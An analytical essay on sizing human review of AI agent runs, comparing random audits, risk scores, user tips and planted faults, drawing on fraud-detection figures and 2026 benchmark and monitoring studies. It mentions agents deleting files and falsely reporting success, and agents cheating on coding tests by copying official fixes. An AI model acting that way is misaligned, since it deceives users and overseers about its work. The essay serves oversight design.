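Suppose one run in 10,000 contains a serious fault, such as an agent deleting a customer's files and reporting success. If p is the share of faulty runs, a reviewer who opens one run at random has a chance of 1 − p of seeing no fault. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is:

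1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, which is 30,000 reviews here. At five minutes each, which is enough only for a short run, they would take 2,500 hours. A long agent session might take two hours to review, and 30,000 reviews of that length would keep more than 30 people busy for a year.

Now suppose a risk score picks out 10,000 of the runs, and faults are 50 times as common in that group, at one in 200.

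| | Runs | Faulty runs | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000,000 | 100 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| High-scoring runs | 10,000 | 50 | 600 | 50 |
| The rest | 990,000 | 50 | about 59,400 | about 4,950 |

Reading only the high-scoring runs saves a lot of time but misses half of the faults. The missed faults may also differ in kind from the ones found. For example, the score might be high when an agent deletes files but low when it quietly changes a hotel's prices.

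Reviewers also overlook faults. If they spot only half, they need twice as many reviews, which means 60,000 for all runs or 1,200 for the high-scoring group. This assumes they miss faults at random. If nobody on the team understands hotel pricing, they may miss every pricing fault however many runs they read.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to plan reviews of AI test records. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of records are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault has to read 59 records and find no faults. That number rises to about 75 for a reviewer who catches 80% of faults and about 120 for one who catches half.

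Finding one fault doesn't reliably show how common such faults are, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out. One fault in 30,000 reviews is compatible with a true rate between one in 5,400 and one in 1.2 million.

Developers can also look for rare failures by generating new answers from a model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to do this than random sampling. The software repeatedly checks partly written answers and concentrates on those that seem most likely to end in the failure. But the developer has to choose the failure in advance, so the method is better for measuring a known danger than for discovering a new one.

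### Four ways to use reviewers' time

| Reviewers' cases | What they can reveal | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Any fault a reviewer can recognise, and roughly how common it is | Very rare faults |
| Flagged cases | False positives, and more about known faults | Whatever the check passes |
| Cases reviewers choose | New schemes and conduct fitted to a rule | Faults that nobody suspects |
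| Appeals and tips | Wrongful decisions, and facts missing from the record | Faults that nobody notices or wants to report |

A wrong rule, such as averaging a claimant's wages, produces many flagged cases and appeals, so reviewers will probably notice it there first. Cara's unreported haircuts produce no flags or appeals, but a neighbour's tip might expose them, as might a random audit if the reviewer asks the right question. Reviewers who choose their own cases could also find her, depending on their judgement, which an office can test by comparing the cases they choose with a random sample.

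The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, publishes figures on how organisations first detect fraud by their own staff. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), its members described 2,402 cases. These are some of the results:

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
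| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees provided 55% of the tips and customers 21%. A colleague may know that a manager's brother owns the company sending the invoices, which won't appear on the invoices.

The survey does not show that tips are 14 times as effective as software, because each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated in a period of less than two years. Software that catches a fraud early may keep it too small to qualify, and a payment that software blocks may never become a case. Many organisations also lack the software. ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that only about half use automated red flags and a similar share use anomaly detection. The survey also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

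The figures are still a good reason to make reporting easy. In ACFE's cases, organisations with a hotline or similar channel took a median of 11 months to detect fraud, compared with 17 months for those without one, though the organisations with a channel may also have been better run in other ways. Users are often the people best placed to report an AI agent's faults.

Suppose the company with a million runs has 500 hours of reviewers' time each month. It might divide them like this:

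| Use | Hours | Cases | What the company could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring runs | 300 | 3,600 | About 18 serious faults |
| Random runs from the rest | 100 | 1,200 | A 95% chance of finding any type of fault that affects one run in 400 |
| Users' complaints and reviewers' own suspicions | 100 | 20, at five hours each | Hard to predict |

If the company moved the 100 hours of random review to high-scoring runs, it would find about six additional serious faults a month. But it could miss a new problem affecting nearly 2,500 runs if the problem didn't raise their scores. I would not treat these proportions as a standard, but some random review is worth keeping.

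The best proportions will differ between companies, but even a little random review can help a lot. In simulations with US tax records, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* found that choosing audits purely by predicted yield badly distorted the estimate of unpaid tax, and that adding a few random audits greatly reduced the distortion.

### How a find becomes a rule

When reviewers discover a scheme and the office writes a rule against it, people change their behavior to avoid the rule. Suppose the benefit office that reimburses moving costs has reviewers read a random tenth of the claims its software passes. After the first year, it adds the rule against split bills, and some claimants then start sending invoices for moves that never happened.

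| | Split bills | Invented moves | Found by reviewers | Found by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: reviewers only | 200 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Year 2: reviewers and rule | 40 | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Year 3: rule only | 10 | 150 | – | 10 |

At the end of the second year, the rule has found 40 faults and the reviewers have found one, so the office cuts the reviewers. In the third year the office records only ten faults and may think it has almost eliminated fraud, but the true number of faults has risen from 50 to 160. If the reviewers had stayed, they would probably have found about 15 of the invented moves, more than enough for somebody to suggest checking that the moving companies exist.

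The one fault the reviewers found in the second year was therefore worth much more than the money on that claim. An office that judges reviewers by the number of faults they find will tend to cut them when its rules are working well, leaving nobody to discover what the next rule should be. The office can slow the cycle by keeping part of its test unpredictable, as Nasdaq does when it refuses listings, but it still needs to learn what people are doing.

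Some agencies use reviewers partly for this purpose. DWP says Britain's Targeted Case Review is also meant to provide insight into "new and emerging ways" to identify fraud and error. The IRS audits about 15,000 randomly chosen US tax returns a year, partly to identify new kinds of noncompliance. It also uses the results to train a risk score that helps select other audits. It doesn't train the score on those other audits, so the score would gradually go out of date if the random audits stopped.

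### Models that look for new schemes

AI models can now do part of the work of looking for new schemes. In OpenAI's search of users' responses, Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break the company's written standards for its models. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the faults. More capable models were also better at this, though OpenAI relied on human experts' labels to establish that.

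A model may still judge a new trick harmless. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a set of coding problems. Some agents searched a project's recorded history, found the official fix and copied it. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, it described the search as a routine step. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick. A newer model might do better, especially now that this trick is public, but that wouldn't show whether it could recognise an unfamiliar one.

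Zhong and colleagues built a tool that leaves this judgement to people:

1. Software breaks each agent's run into single actions and summarises them.
2. It places similar actions close together on a map.
3. It highlights actions that are much more common in one group, such as one model's runs, than in the others.
4. A person reads a few of the highlighted actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

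The tool exposed a similar, previously unreported flaw in another coding test, Commit0. After the test's maintainers removed the old code from the project histories, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 19%. Across three tests, reviewers using the tool read 6 to 23 times fewer actions to reach a confirmed problem than they would have with random sampling.

This is good evidence that a company can manage with far fewer reviewers if software chooses what they read. It is weaker evidence that a company needs none, because people still made the final judgement. The tool also works less well on a fault that is equally common in every group, and a fault in a single run may not stand out on the map.

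Adding faults that reviewers find to a monitor's instructions can also make the monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions of several model judges. At a threshold where 5% of honest runs raised a false alarm, the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%, but the share caught by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led GPT-5.4-mini to focus on those tricks and neglect others. Whenever a company adds a fault to a monitor's instructions, it should therefore retest the monitor on other faults.

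### Tests to run before removing reviewers

A company can start by having reviewers and software judge the same runs separately for a few months, as in the test suggested for Meta's moderators. Reviewers should work as they normally do, including asking users questions and following up suspicions, because a test that gives them only the records will leave out much of what they might add.

The company should remove reviewers only if they check enough random runs to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious faults missed by the software, and find none. If they find none in 3,000 runs, the rate is probably below one in 1,000, assuming they would have recognised the faults. At a million runs a month, that could still mean almost 1,000 missed faults. This may be acceptable for clumsy summaries but not for deleted files. To show that the rate is probably below one in 10,000, reviewers would need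 to check 30,000 runs without finding a missed fault.

A parallel run should also check the results separately for each type of fault. Mohl and colleagues tested automated scanners that look for flaws in AI tests, such as questions a model could answer by guessing. They had people grade both flagged and unflagged records. One scanner, based on GPT-5.4, caught an estimated 93% of the guessing problems that people confirmed, but only 25% of the cases with unclear instructions about answer format. The scanners also found some flaws that the human graders would have struggled to find without help, so a parallel run can also reveal what reviewers miss.

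Serious faults may be too rare for parallel running to turn up many, so the company can also plant some. GAO, the US federal auditor, tests the federal health insurance marketplace this way, applying for subsidised cover in the names of people who don't exist. GAO's *Patient Protection And Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that the marketplace approved all four fictitious applicants for 2024. Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025) reports that 18 of the 20 fictitious applicants for 2025 had subsidised cover as of September 2025.

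GAO warns that these results don't generalise to everyone enrolled. They show that a false applicant can get through, but not how many do. GAO also found nearly 66,000 Social Security numbers with more than a year's worth of cover in 2024, a pattern it could detect by comparing enrolment records but not by planting applications.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a set of real agent runs for testing AI monitors that contain natural and artificial cheating. A monitor has to identify the commands the agent used to cheat, and it gets no credit for only flagging the whole run as suspicious.

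Planted faults can be too easy to find. Mohl and colleagues gave agents access to the correct answers, but many agents ignored them and did the work honestly, which left nothing for a scanner to detect. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answers, the scanners almost always detected it, but real cheating is rarely so obvious. A better test would use faults that reviewers have found in real runs, along with some invented by people who haven't seen how the software works.

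Reviewers should be removed only if the software catches at least as many planted faults of every serious type as they do. If it catches all 60 planted faults of one type, it probably misses fewer than 5% of faults like those. The test gives little evidence about types of fault that nobody thought to plant.

To find new faults, the company should keep reviewing a random sample of runs after most of the reviewers have gone. Reading 300 runs a month would take 25 hours at five minutes each, and would give a 95% chance of finding a new fault that affects one run in 100 within a month. Over a year, the 3,600 reviews would give the same chance of finding a fault that affects one run in 1,200. Much rarer faults probably wouldn't appear in the sample, so the company would still need users' reports and software that looks for unusual patterns.

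Before it cuts any jobs, the company should write down which findings would make it restore reviewers, such as one serious fault of a type the software had passed. It also needs to keep enough experienced people to expand review again if that happens. The remaining reviewers will mostly read runs without faults and may become less alert, so the company should plant a few faults in their sample and track how many they catch.
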